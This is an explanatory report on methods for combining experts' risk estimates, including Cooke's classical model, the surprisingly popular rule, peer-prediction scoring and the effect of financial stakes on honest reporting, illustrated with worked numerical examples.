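Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009), in *Collective Revelation*, set out to reward honesty and measure expertise in the same procedure. Each expert gives an estimate and then says how she would change it if she saw hypothetical new evidence, instead of being asked directly for a second-order prediction. An expert who already has a lot of evidence will change her estimate less.

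Suppose everyone starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen one faulty valve in 20. Maria then tests 20 valves and finds three faulty, so she has effectively seen four in 40 and says 10%. Tom tests 180 and finds five faulty, which makes six in 200, and says 3%. The organiser asks both what they would say if ten more tests turned up five faulty valves. Maria would say 9/50, or 18%, and Tom would say 11/210, or 5.24%. The organiser can then calculate how much evidence lies behind each estimate:

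evidence = (hypothetical faults − hypothetical tests × revised estimate) / (revised estimate − original estimate)

For Maria this is (5 − 10 × 0.18) / 0.08, or 40 valves, and for Tom it is 200. The organiser subtracts the 20 they had in common and finds that Maria tested 20 and Tom 180. He then adds everything up, counting the shared evidence once, and gets nine faulty valves in 220, or 4.1%. A simple average of their estimates would have been 6.5%.

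To reward honesty, the organiser uses each expert's reported beliefs to work out what that expert expects the others to have seen as evidence. The organiser then infers the others' evidence from their answers and scores the expert's forecast against it by squared error. With at least three experts, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to score better by lying if the others are honest.

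The organiser has to know the common prior, and the experts' evidence has to be independent. Goel and colleagues call independence by far their most stringent assumption. In their example, two people each see two of three coins. If both honestly report one head and one tail, the organiser can't tell whether there are two heads or two tails in total, because the organiser doesn't know which coin they both saw.

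The measure of expertise is also sensitive to rounding. The organiser credits Tom with 205 tests if he rounds his revised estimate to 5%, but with 127 if he says 6%. For a disaster without precedents, the organiser would struggle to describe hypothetical evidence that every expert would interpret the same way.

### How much the methods improve real estimates

Rilling compared the formulas on twelve datasets that other researchers collected, mostly from groups of about 50 to 165 people. The table gives the reduction in root mean squared error compared with a simple average for eight of the datasets.

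| Task | Minimal pivot | Palley and Satopää | Peker | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone has private tosses | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Biased coins, some people have private tosses | 16% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Biased coins, informed people all saw the same extra tosses | 8% | 7% | 13% | 8% |
| Science statements, easiest | 14% | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| Science statements, hardest | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
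| Grocery prices | 7% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The neutral pivot had the smallest error in eight of the twelve sets. The median, which risk surveys usually report, did worse than the simple average in ten. For calories, the best value of k would have been 5.7, so even the neutral pivot moved the estimate far too little. In the first round of basketball, no value of k would have reduced the error by as much as 1%. Many expert panels aren't much larger than five people, and when Rilling drew random groups of about that size from the data, the neutral pivot did poorly because the two averages are unreliable in groups that small.

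Martinie and colleagues wrote the science statements, a set of 500 true or false statements at the level of US schools. They paid participants a flat fee and analysed answers from 459 people, who each judged 100 statements. On a scale where 100 is perfect, gap-based weighting scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average and 4.2 points higher than the minimal pivot. At the hardest level, it scored about nine points higher than the simple average.

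These figures are for a version that also pushes the final probability away from 50%. Some of the benefit could have come from this adjustment, but weighting still outperformed the average by 6.2 points when Martinie and colleagues adjusted the average in the same way. They found no significant difference between the methods on Palley and Soll's college basketball forecasts, and they suggest that the group contained no experts.

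Other sports forecasts were a harder test of the surprisingly popular rule than questions about state capitals. According to Rutchick and colleagues, a 2018 study by Lee and colleagues found mixed results for American football. Among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule beat many media pundits and the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight, but a simple majority vote beat the rule. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, then ran three studies of their own and used quizzes to identify who knew the subject.

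| People and events | Events | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, best on the quiz | 216 | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 2018 US elections, everyone | 110 | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 110 | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
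| Elections, best on the quiz | 110 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly fans and bettors | 465 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule works best for people with tested knowledge, but the margins are narrow. In the football study, among the students who did best on the quiz, the rule got one more game right than the confidence-weighted vote. Selecting students by quiz score made a larger difference, raising the rule's accuracy by nearly nine points. Self-declared expertise was a poor guide, and in the elections the rule did worst among people who claimed to be experts.

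Small studies often can't detect the surprisingly popular rule's advantage over a majority vote. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a majority vote was already right 86% of the time, so the surprisingly popular rule was significantly better in only 40% of simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents. Which rule is best in theory also depends on the assumptions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which studies how to combine answers from language models, proves that a majority vote does better on average than the surprisingly popular rule under the paper's assumptions. An inverse rule, which uses the predictions that would follow if the models had given other answers, does better than both.

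The gains probably shrink outside the laboratory because fewer people have private evidence that settles the question. In the coin experiments, the researchers gave people private evidence and showed them which tosses were shared. In the quiz about capitals, some people knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Before a basketball game, nobody knows the result, and even someone who understands the teams perfectly will often be wrong. Fans also read the same injury reports and betting odds. If private evidence is scarce, the gap between estimates and predictions is largely noise and people's mistaken ideas about each other, both of which these formulas amplify.

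### Why almost no test concerns rare disasters

A researcher needs outcomes to find out which formula is more accurate, but Lehmann notes that low-probability events are by definition rarely observable. Suppose each risk in a set has a true probability of 2%, and one formula estimates 2% while another estimates 1%. The expected difference between their squared errors is only 0.0001 per question, while chance makes the difference vary by about 0.0028. A researcher would need about 3,000 independent questions to tell them apart with the usual level of confidence. The science test, the largest of these trials, had 500 statements, and half of them were true.

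Results from such balanced questions may not carry over to small risks. Martinie and colleagues' adjustment away from 50% helped on true-or-false statements. But it shrinks small risks, as the adjustment for proxy scores does, and would turn the accident panel's 11.6% into 0.6%. Pivoting can produce impossible values. If experts give an average estimate of 1% and predict that others will average 2%, the neutral pivot is −1%, which Rilling's procedure would raise to zero. An organiser could avoid negative values by pivoting on a logarithmic scale, but none of these trials tested that.

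The shortage of outcomes isn't a problem in Palley and Soll's coin experiments, because the experimenter knows each coin's true probability and can compare estimates with it directly. The minimal pivot tended to help most with coins that landed heads about half the time, and less with coins that almost always or almost never landed heads.

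## Weighting experts by test questions and by peer scores

An organiser who can't check an expert's estimate of a rare disaster can still check her answers to other questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, based his classical model for combining experts' estimates on this idea and set it out in a 1991 book. The organiser gives each expert test questions from her own field, scores her answers, and turns the scores into expertise weights for the estimates he wants. The model requires no second-order predictions. Researchers have since used it to assess melting ice sheets, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease.

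### From test answers to weights

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. She should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The three estimates divide the scale into four bins. If she judges her uncertainty correctly, the four bins will contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run.

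The calibration score measures how well the true values fit this pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for N test questions:

T = 2N × sum over bins of actual share × ln(actual share / expected share)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The organiser calculates it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A good fit gives a score near 1 and a poor fit a score near 0.

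An expert can do well on this measure with wide ranges that tell the organiser very little. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones:

information score = sum over bins of expected share × ln(expected share / bin's share of the scale)

The organiser averages this over the test questions. The scale for each question covers all the experts' figures and the true value, with 10% added at each end. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

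Suppose three engineers answer ten questions about how many valves of various types, out of 100, needed repair last year. Each answer is on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows one typical answer from each engineer. For simplicity, assume that each engineer's other nine answers earn the same information score as the one shown.

| | Nina | Olga | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical low, middle and high figures | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 | 45, 50, 55 |
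| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 66% | 34% | 0% |

Petra's information score is nearly eight times Nina's, but six of the ten true values fell outside Petra's ranges, so her calibration score is almost 400 times lower than Nina's. The organiser then asks for the chance that more than 20 valves of a new type will fail next year. If Nina says 10%, Olga 40% and Petra 90%, the weighted estimate is 20%, compared with 47% for a simple average.

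In practice, the organiser tries several cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest product of scores. Calleo notes that this typically puts most of the weight on one or two people.

Bad luck can also ruin an expert's score, especially when the test questions are related. One panel estimated the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. An unforeseen worldwide surge would have pushed many of the answers above the experts' ranges, and the formula would have counted that one surprise several times. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depend on how he models the connections between questions.

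Across 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The figure would still be 53% if related questions had halved the information in every study. Many experts give ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place, and equal weighting includes them all.

### The dispute over equal weights

The estimates that organisers care about rarely get checked, so researchers have to judge the classical model by its test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions each. When they scored the combined estimates on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the studies.

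*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to an earlier comparison of this kind. Using the same questions to set the weights and to test them doesn't show that the weights work on new questions, and judging the result by the product of calibration and information favours a method that sets its weights using that product.

Colson and Cooke addressed the first objection by setting the weights on 80% of each study's test questions and scoring the combined estimates on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The product of scores was on average 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights.

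All of that gain came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. The product of the two scores was still higher. An organiser who mainly fears failing to anticipate a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges that equal weights produce.

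Answering the second objection requires a different measure of success. Eggstaff and colleagues compared how close each method's middle estimate came to the true value, and performance weights came closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. The 75 million figure overstates the amount of evidence, because the predictions came from repeatedly re-splitting the test questions of 62 studies. The result is still better evidence that the weights favour people who know more, because this measure doesn't reward narrow ranges.

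Other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

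Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights, because it always shifts weight toward the expert who was wrong about that question just before the tester asks it. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight, and the combined estimate for heads is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined estimate for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. If the tester leaves out a head instead, the estimate for heads falls to 32%.

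The argument shows the direction of the bias but not its size in real studies, where experts rarely disagree so symmetrically. Colson and Cooke also found large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software. On balance, the evidence favours performance weights by a moderate margin that depends on the panel. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, the product for performance weights was 1.54 times that for equal weights, but in the other studies it was only 1.14 times.

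The cut-off may partly explain why the margin isn't larger. In Calleo's simulations, weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, the reduction was at most 6%, and in one case the error rose slightly.

### Judging forecasters by their peers

An organiser who has many questions but no answers yet can try to find the good forecasters by comparing them with each other. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested five ways of doing this, all of which use only people's forecasts, without outcomes or second-order predictions.

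Three of the five methods measure agreement beyond chance. Suppose two people each answer yes to half of 40 questions. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to about ten questions. If they both say yes to 16, the scoring is based on the assumption that the truth explains the extra agreement. A person who says no to everything scores zero, because her answers match other people's only as often as chance predicts.

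The other two score each forecast against a stand-in for the outcome. One of these is proxy scoring. The other, surrogate scoring, draws a yes or no from the other forecasts, estimates how often such draws are wrong, and corrects for it. If the draw is wrong 20% of the time, the corrected error is

(0.8 × squared error against the draw − 0.2 × squared error against its opposite) / 0.6

A forecaster who says 90% gets an error score of −0.26 if the draw is yes and 1.08 if it is no. When the event really happens, the draw is yes 80% of the time, so her average error is 0.8 × (−0.26) + 0.2 × 1.08, or about 0.01. This is exactly the error she would have received if the organiser had known the outcome.

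Wang and colleagues then kept the top tenth of forecasters by peer score, or the top ten if that was more people, and averaged their forecasts. They tried this on 14 datasets, seven from forecasting tournaments and seven from Prelec and colleagues' experiments. The Prelec datasets include second-order predictions, so they allow a comparison with the minimal pivot. The table gives average errors on a scale from 0 to 2, where always answering 50% has an error of 0.5.

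| Method | All 14 datasets | Seven datasets with second-order predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Minimal pivot | not available | 0.42 |
| Best forecasters by peer score (five versions) | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.32 to 0.34 |

With enough questions, peer scores improved the estimates more than the second-order predictions did, but the gains were uneven. In one large tournament dataset, the error fell from 0.17 to between 0.07 and 0.08, while in another, simple averaging was slightly better than all five versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores were unreliable in the tournament datasets with weaker results because people made fewer than about 40 forecasts each.

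The method also relies on forecasters making independent mistakes. Wang and colleagues advise caution if people have discussed the questions beforehand. Experts who share a mistaken theory will agree with each other more than they would by chance, and if there are enough of them, they will get the best peer scores. In one dataset where the majority was right only 62% of the time, all five versions of the method did worse than a simple average. The rule would also have little effect on a panel of twelve, since it would keep ten of the experts.

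Most tournaments have both closed and open questions. In *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) combine accuracy on the closed questions with peer scores on the open ones. If an expert has answered 60 questions and 15 have closed, the organiser can judge her on all 60.

### Using peers even when the outcomes are known

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, argue that peer forecasts are useful even after every outcome is known, because a single outcome is a noisy measure of skill. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, an expert who said 6% scores very badly, though she would score well against a good estimate of the probability, such as 4%.

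Their mechanism, whose name stands for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", produces such an estimate for each expert and each question. The organiser finds the other forecasters who were most accurate on the remaining questions and averages their forecasts for the question being scored. He then scores the expert by the squared distance between her forecast and this average. In the data, averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5% came closest to the outcomes.

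Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions, and on a government tournament with 58 questions and 304 people. They scored forecasters on random sets of questions and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted this accuracy better than ordinary accuracy scores. They analysed old forecasts, so they couldn't test whether people would answer honestly under the new rule. Their proof that people would answer honestly covers an ideal contest that scores them against the true probabilities, which an organiser doesn't know.

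For rare disasters, WOMAC has the same problem as ordinary scoring. Suppose experts forecast 50 events that each have a 1% chance of happening. There is a 61% chance that none of them happens, and in that case the "most accurate" forecasters are those who gave the lowest numbers. WOMAC then scores everyone else against the average of those forecasters' answers, so an expert who correctly said 1% scores worse than one who said zero.

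### From answerable questions to catastrophes

All of these weights assume that skill on one set of questions carries over to another, and there is good evidence that it does when the questions are similar. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, call past accuracy the most consistent predictor of future accuracy. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Skill also seems to carry over between question formats. Wang and colleagues used peer scores from yes/no questions to choose forecasters for questions with several possible outcomes. Averaging these forecasters' predictions significantly beat a simple average in four or five of six datasets.

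Subject knowledge also affects experts' scores. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical school had better calibration and information scores than their students on technical questions. This supports Cooke's practice of taking test questions from the experts' own field.

But the outcomes in these tests were already known or became known soon afterwards. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that tournament organisers with enough resources ask thousands of people 100 or more questions that close within six to nine months, then select the top 2%. People chosen this way have shown that they can forecast events a few months ahead. They may have done so by expecting things to stay the same, which usually works for such questions but may work poorly for a technology that changes quickly over decades.

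Test questions are also a poor check on how well experts judge very small probabilities. In the classical model, an expert's range leaves 5% in each tail, so on average only one true value in ten should fall outside her ranges. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five above her middle figures and five below, gets a calibration score of 0.55, not much below Nina's 0.68. The organiser can't tell from this whether true values would fall in each of her 5% tails 5% of the time or 0.5% of the time, and a risk of extinction lies even further into the tail.

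The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct but limited comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI risk. The two groups were about equally accurate on near-term questions, so weighting them by that accuracy would give them roughly equal weight. Averaging their median estimates for extinction, 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, would then give about 1.7%, which is not what a typical member of either group believes.

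This comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether the more accurate members of each group gave higher or lower estimates. The superforecasters who were best at reciprocal scoring gave especially low estimates, but reciprocal scoring measures skill at predicting other people's forecasts, so this result isn't evidence that accurate forecasters see less danger. Test questions are more useful for identifying people like Petra, whose ranges are plainly too narrow, than for choosing between two competent groups that disagree about the distant future.

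### What the organiser has to collect

Gap-based weights, which depend on how far an expert's estimate is from her prediction of the other experts' average, need far less information than any of these methods.

| Source of the weights | Questions per expert | Outcomes needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | 7 to 17 test questions in Colson and Cooke's studies | All test questions | Skill carries over from the test questions |
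| Peer scores | Dozens, shared with many other people | None | Forecasters make independent mistakes |
| Peer scores plus accuracy | Dozens | Some | Both of the above |
| WOMAC | Dozens | All | The most accurate peers are close to the true probability |
| Gap-based weights | One, plus a second-order prediction | None | A large gap comes from private evidence |

A small panel that meets once to assess a single risk can't supply dozens of forecasts, which leaves the classical model and gap-based weights. The classical model takes more work. Hanea and Nane describe it as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and the organiser has to find questions whose answers the experts don't already know. But those questions provide a check that second-order predictions can't. Gap-based weighting can give most of the influence to an engineer who is confidently wrong, whereas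 ten test questions about last year's valve repairs will probably reveal her overconfidence if she is just as overconfident about those.

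## What a stake does to the payments and to the group estimate

Test questions can expose an engineer who is honestly overconfident, but they can't detect one who judges risks well and hides her conclusions. She usually has a stake in the answer, and the proofs behind the payment schemes don't account for it.

Her stake may depend on her own answer. If her manager can find out that she wrote "yes", she has a reason to write "no" even if the organiser never publishes the survey. Or it may depend on the published result. If she owns shares in the company, for example, she has a reason to write "no" even if nobody can trace her answer.

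### A stake in one's own answer

Under the Bayesian truth serum, someone in the accident survey whose honest answer is yes can expect to lose 0.30 points by answering no. Suppose answering no is worth $1,000 to her because she fears for her promotion, feels loyal to her department or doesn't like to think of herself as working at a dangerous plant. She then does better by answering honestly only if the organiser pays more than about $3,300 a point.

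He can't tell who has a stake, so he has to offer everyone that price. A yes answer scores −0.59 in the safe world, a loss of about $1,950, so he needs to pay a fixed fee of that size so that nobody ends up owing him money. Honest staff also earn an average of about 0.07 points each, or $230. For 100 staff he pays about $220,000 in total, even if he gives the prediction score almost no weight. If people's opinions depended only slightly on the facts, so that the margin for the truth was 0.02, he would have to pay $50,000 a point.

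Baillon and colleagues include a stake of this kind in their theory of peer betting, in which people bet on the share of yes answers. They add a cost of giving the embarrassing answer, whether or not it is true, and a cost of lying, because many people dislike it. Someone who thinks yes will say so if

cost of admitting it < cost of lying + 2 × scale × (yes rate she now expects − yes rate everyone expected beforehand)

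In the accident survey those rates are 50% and 40%, so with a scale of $100 the bet outweighs an embarrassment of up to $20, plus whatever she would pay to avoid lying. If admitting the risk costs her $1,000 and she doesn't mind lying, the scale has to exceed $5,000. If she would pay $600 to avoid lying, it only has to exceed $2,000.

It takes less embarrassment to discourage people from thinking about a risk than to make them lie about it. With a scale of $100 and no embarrassment, forming an opinion about accidents is worth $8 to a member of staff. If admitting a risk costs her $15 in embarrassment, she would still admit it, but forming an opinion is now worth only $2, because she has a 40% chance of ending up $5 worse off and a 60% chance of gaining $6.67. If forming an opinion takes $5 worth of effort, she answers no without thinking. In Baillon and colleagues' model, nobody lies consciously,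 because people who would find the truth too awkward to report avoid learning it. Baillon and colleagues assume that the embarrassment is mild and exclude major incentives to lie, so their model was not meant to cover a $1,000 stake.

### A stake in the published result

Suppose each member of staff would lose $100,000 if the published share of yes answers rose from zero to 100%, and proportionately less for a smaller rise. One answer among 100 moves the share by one percentage point, so a false no saves the person who gives it $1,000, and the organiser again needs to pay about $3,300 per point of score. Among 1,000 staff, a false no saves $100, and $330 per point is enough. In a panel of twelve, it saves more than $8,000, and the same margin requires over $27,000 per point. The total bill stays about the same because the payment per point falls as the number of people rises.

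Many decisions depend on a threshold, which changes the value of a lie. Suppose staff lose the whole $100,000 if at least 50 of the 100 answers are yes, because a regulator would then close the plant. One person's answer matters only if exactly 49 of the other 99 people say yes. If the others are honest, someone who thinks yes puts the chance of this at about 0.65%, so a lie is worth about $650 to her. If the threshold is 60, which is close to the number of yes answers she expects in the risky world, her answer has about a 6% chance of deciding the outcome and a lie is worth about $6,100.

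Stakes are harder to overcome when experts report a probability instead of yes or no. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, and one whose property would lose value if the barriers were built may understate it. The city will eventually see whether the hurricane comes, so it can pay the scientists by a proper scoring rule. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that even then, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision.

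The reason is that a small lie costs very little under such a rule. Suppose 100 experts give estimates, the city uses the average, and each expert would lose $100,000 if that average rose from zero to 100%. An expert then gains $10 for each percentage point she takes off her own estimate. Under a squared-error rule that pays up to $10,000, the first point costs her only $1, but the penalty grows with the square of the number of points.

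| She understates her belief by | Gain from the stake | Expected loss of payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 5 points | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 10 points | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Her best strategy is to understate by five points, so she says 7% if she believes 12%. If the city raises the maximum payment to $50,000, she understates by one point. That is a small error for someone who believes 12%, but someone who believes 1% would report zero. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow such a small lie, so a large enough reward can make honesty strictly better.

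For decisions based on an average, Wüthrich and colleagues show that the distortion is proportional to the experts' total stakes and inversely proportional to both the total budget and the number of experts. Adding experts who have no stake therefore reduces the distortion. If each new expert has the same stake as the others and the total budget stays fixed, the increase in total stakes cancels this reduction.

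### How a whole staff can settle on the same lie

Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020), in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives*, analyse a yes-or-no survey in which nobody can check the answers and all the respondents gain from the same lie. (Naman Goel did not work on *Collective Revelation*.) In their main example, users of a web service report whether it was fast enough, and each gets a refund equal to a fixed sum R times the share of users who report bad service. Without any other payment, reporting bad service pays each user the most, whatever they experienced and whatever the others do. Goel and colleagues call this the denial strategy. If everyone follows it, 100% of the reports are of bad service and each user collects the full refund.

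The accident survey has the same structure if staff gain $100,000 times the share of no answers, and saying no is then the denial strategy. To counter it, Goel and colleagues use a version of the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching a colleague on a rare answer. Suppose the company has many similar plants, half of them risky, and 100 staff answer about each. If everyone is honest, 40% of all the answers are yes. The organiser compares each person's answer with that of a random colleague at the same plant:

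payment if they match = scale × (1 / overall share of that answer − 1)

payment if they differ = −scale

Someone who thinks yes expects half of her colleagues at the plant to say yes. The truth earns her 0.5/0.4 − 1, or 0.25 times the scale on average, and a false no earns 0.5/0.6 − 1, or −0.17 times the scale. The difference is about 0.42. Goel and colleagues call this number the self-predictor value, δ, and prove that honesty is an equilibrium among n respondents if

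scale > R / (n × δ)

Here the scale must exceed 100,000 / (100 × 0.417), or about $2,400. The organiser needs only an estimate of δ to set it. If he overestimates δ at 0.5, he sets the scale at about $2,000, and someone who thinks yes still gains $167 by lying. If he underestimates δ, he pays more than necessary, but honesty remains an equilibrium.

The web service company can fund these payments from what it saves by not refunding everyone in full. Goel and colleagues simulated this with 339 users' measurements of 5,825 services, and the savings came close to the maximum with about 40 users per service. The organiser of a risk survey has no such savings, because somebody else pays the stake.

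#### Why denial survives the payments

Even with the right scale, honesty is only one equilibrium. Another is for staff at every plant to say no. The overall share of no answers is then 100%, so a match pays nothing, but anyone who alone says yes also gets no payment and loses $1,000. Staff also gain more when they all say no. Each person gains the full $100,000, whereas honest staff gain about $60,400 on average ($60,000 from the stake and $400 from the organiser). The organiser would have to pay an average of over $40,000 a person to make honesty worth more than denial.

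In surveys without outside stakes, an organiser can choose a scoring rule for peer prediction that gives honesty a higher expected payment than any other equilibrium, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows. However, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that no scheme can guarantee that honesty is the best equilibrium for everyone. With an outside stake, Goel and colleagues prove that if denial is an equilibrium, an organiser can't make honesty pay more than denial unless the total payments exceed the full refund.

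Denial is also easier to reach than the dishonest equilibria of an ordinary survey, such as swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no", which staff must first agree to do. Staff who all own shares in the company can settle on denial without discussing it, because each can see which answer helps the share price and knows that her colleagues can see it too.

Under the Bayesian truth serum, even lies that everyone expects make honesty less rewarding. When half the staff always say no, telling the truth scores only 0.17 points more than lying. At $3,300 a point, lying then costs someone who thinks yes $560, compared with about $1,000 when everyone else is honest. A person with a $700 stake would therefore lie in this group but tell the truth among honest colleagues.

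#### A few honest people

Goel and colleagues find that everyone saying no is no longer an equilibrium if some fraction of the staff always tell the truth. Neither the organiser nor the other staff need to know who the honest people are, as long as everyone believes they exist. If 10% of staff are honest and the rest say no, only 4% of all answers are yes. Someone who thinks yes expects 5% yes answers at her own plant, a quarter more than the overall share, so answering yes still has a positive expected payment.

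The table shows the scale that makes it worthwhile for her to answer yes instead of denying. If her yes doesn't match, she loses an amount equal to the scale.

| Share of colleagues who are honest | Scale needed | Chance that her yes matches | Payment if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,400 | 50% | $3,600 |
| 10% | $3,840 | 5% | $92,160 |
| 1% | $3,984 | 0.5% | about $992,000 |

The scale hardly rises between the last two rows, which makes the result look stronger than it is. (Goel and colleagues write that δ falls as the honest share rises, but by their formula it rises, which is why the scale is lowest in the first row.) When 10% of colleagues are honest, telling the truth is a gamble with a 5% chance of winning $92,000 and a 95% chance of losing $3,840. The proof assumes people care only about the average payment, but a cautious employee would probably prefer to say no.

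Goel and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same stake in the same direction, and they leave groups with opposing interests for future work. They mention LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark based on figures that banks reported, as a survey whose respondents had a direct financial interest in the result.

### What lies do to the group estimate

An organiser who doesn't pay experts for honesty may still hope to correct their answers afterwards. The hypothetical examples below show how the organiser's formulas respond to lies.

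Suppose the plant really is risky, so 60% of staff think the answer is yes. Half of that 60% answer no anyway, which leaves 30% of staff answering yes. The surprisingly popular rule may still pick yes, depending on how many yes answers people predict.

| What people predict | Actual share of yes | Average predicted share | Answer the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresees the lies | 30% | 43% | No (wrong) |
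| Everyone foresees them | 30% | 22% | Yes (right) |
| Everyone foresees them, but the liars claim to expect 60% | 30% | 32% | No (wrong) |

In the second row, the lies halve the actual share and everyone halves their prediction, so yes remains more common than predicted. A majority vote would get this case wrong. The third row shows why it matters that liars answer both questions. By predicting many yes answers, they raise the average prediction against which the actual share is compared. Each liar's prediction raises that average by 0.35 points, while her false answer lowers the actual share by a full point, so the false prediction distorts the comparison about a third as much as the false answer.

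Paying for accurate predictions discourages experts from misreporting them. If the prediction score has full weight, an expert who expects 25% of answers to be yes but predicts 60% gives up about 0.25 points, or over $800 at $3,300 a point. If the organiser gives the score almost no weight to save money, almost none of this penalty remains.

When a question has more than two answers, the rule can fail even if everyone predicts perfectly. *Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (Kong, 2021) gives an example in which people know for certain whether a product is good, so-so or bad, but answer at random, with odds that depend on what they know.

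| True quality | Answer "good" | Answer "so-so" | Answer "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| So-so | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Bad | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | 52.7% | 39.3% | 8% |

Whether the product is so-so or bad, "bad" exceeds its expected share by the largest factor, so the rule picks "bad" in both cases. Kong's alternative sorts several similar questions into groups by comparing their patterns of answers. With enough respondents, the grouping stays the same whatever strategy people use, provided their answers still depend on what they know. The organiser needs the true answers to a few of the questions to label the groups. For yes-or-no questions, the method is equivalent to the surprisingly popular rule, so it offers nothing new for the accident survey.

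#### Lies and expertise weights

Gap-based weighting uses a large gap between someone's estimate and her prediction of the others' average as a sign of knowledge, but she can create such a gap by lying. Suppose an insider believes a risk is 20% and expects the others to average 15%, while a colleague says 12% and predicts 10%. If both are honest, their gaps are 5 and 2 points, and the weighted estimate is 17.7%. If the insider says 1% instead and still predicts 15%, her gap grows to 14 points. The lie gives her seven times her colleague's weight and lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

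We can see how much damage one person can do by returning to the five engineers used earlier to compare the formulas. Their honest estimates were 4%, 5%, 5%, 12% and 14%. Suppose the last engineer, E, reports 0% instead of 14%. In the third column she keeps her honest prediction that the others will average 9%, and in the fourth she raises it to 30%.

| Method | Everyone honest | E says 0%, predicts 9% | E says 0%, predicts 30% |
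|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Simple average | 8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Minimal pivot | 10% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Neutral pivot | 12% | 3.6% | 0% (after raising a negative result to zero) |
| Gap-based weights | 11.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Peker's method | 12% | 5% | 5% |

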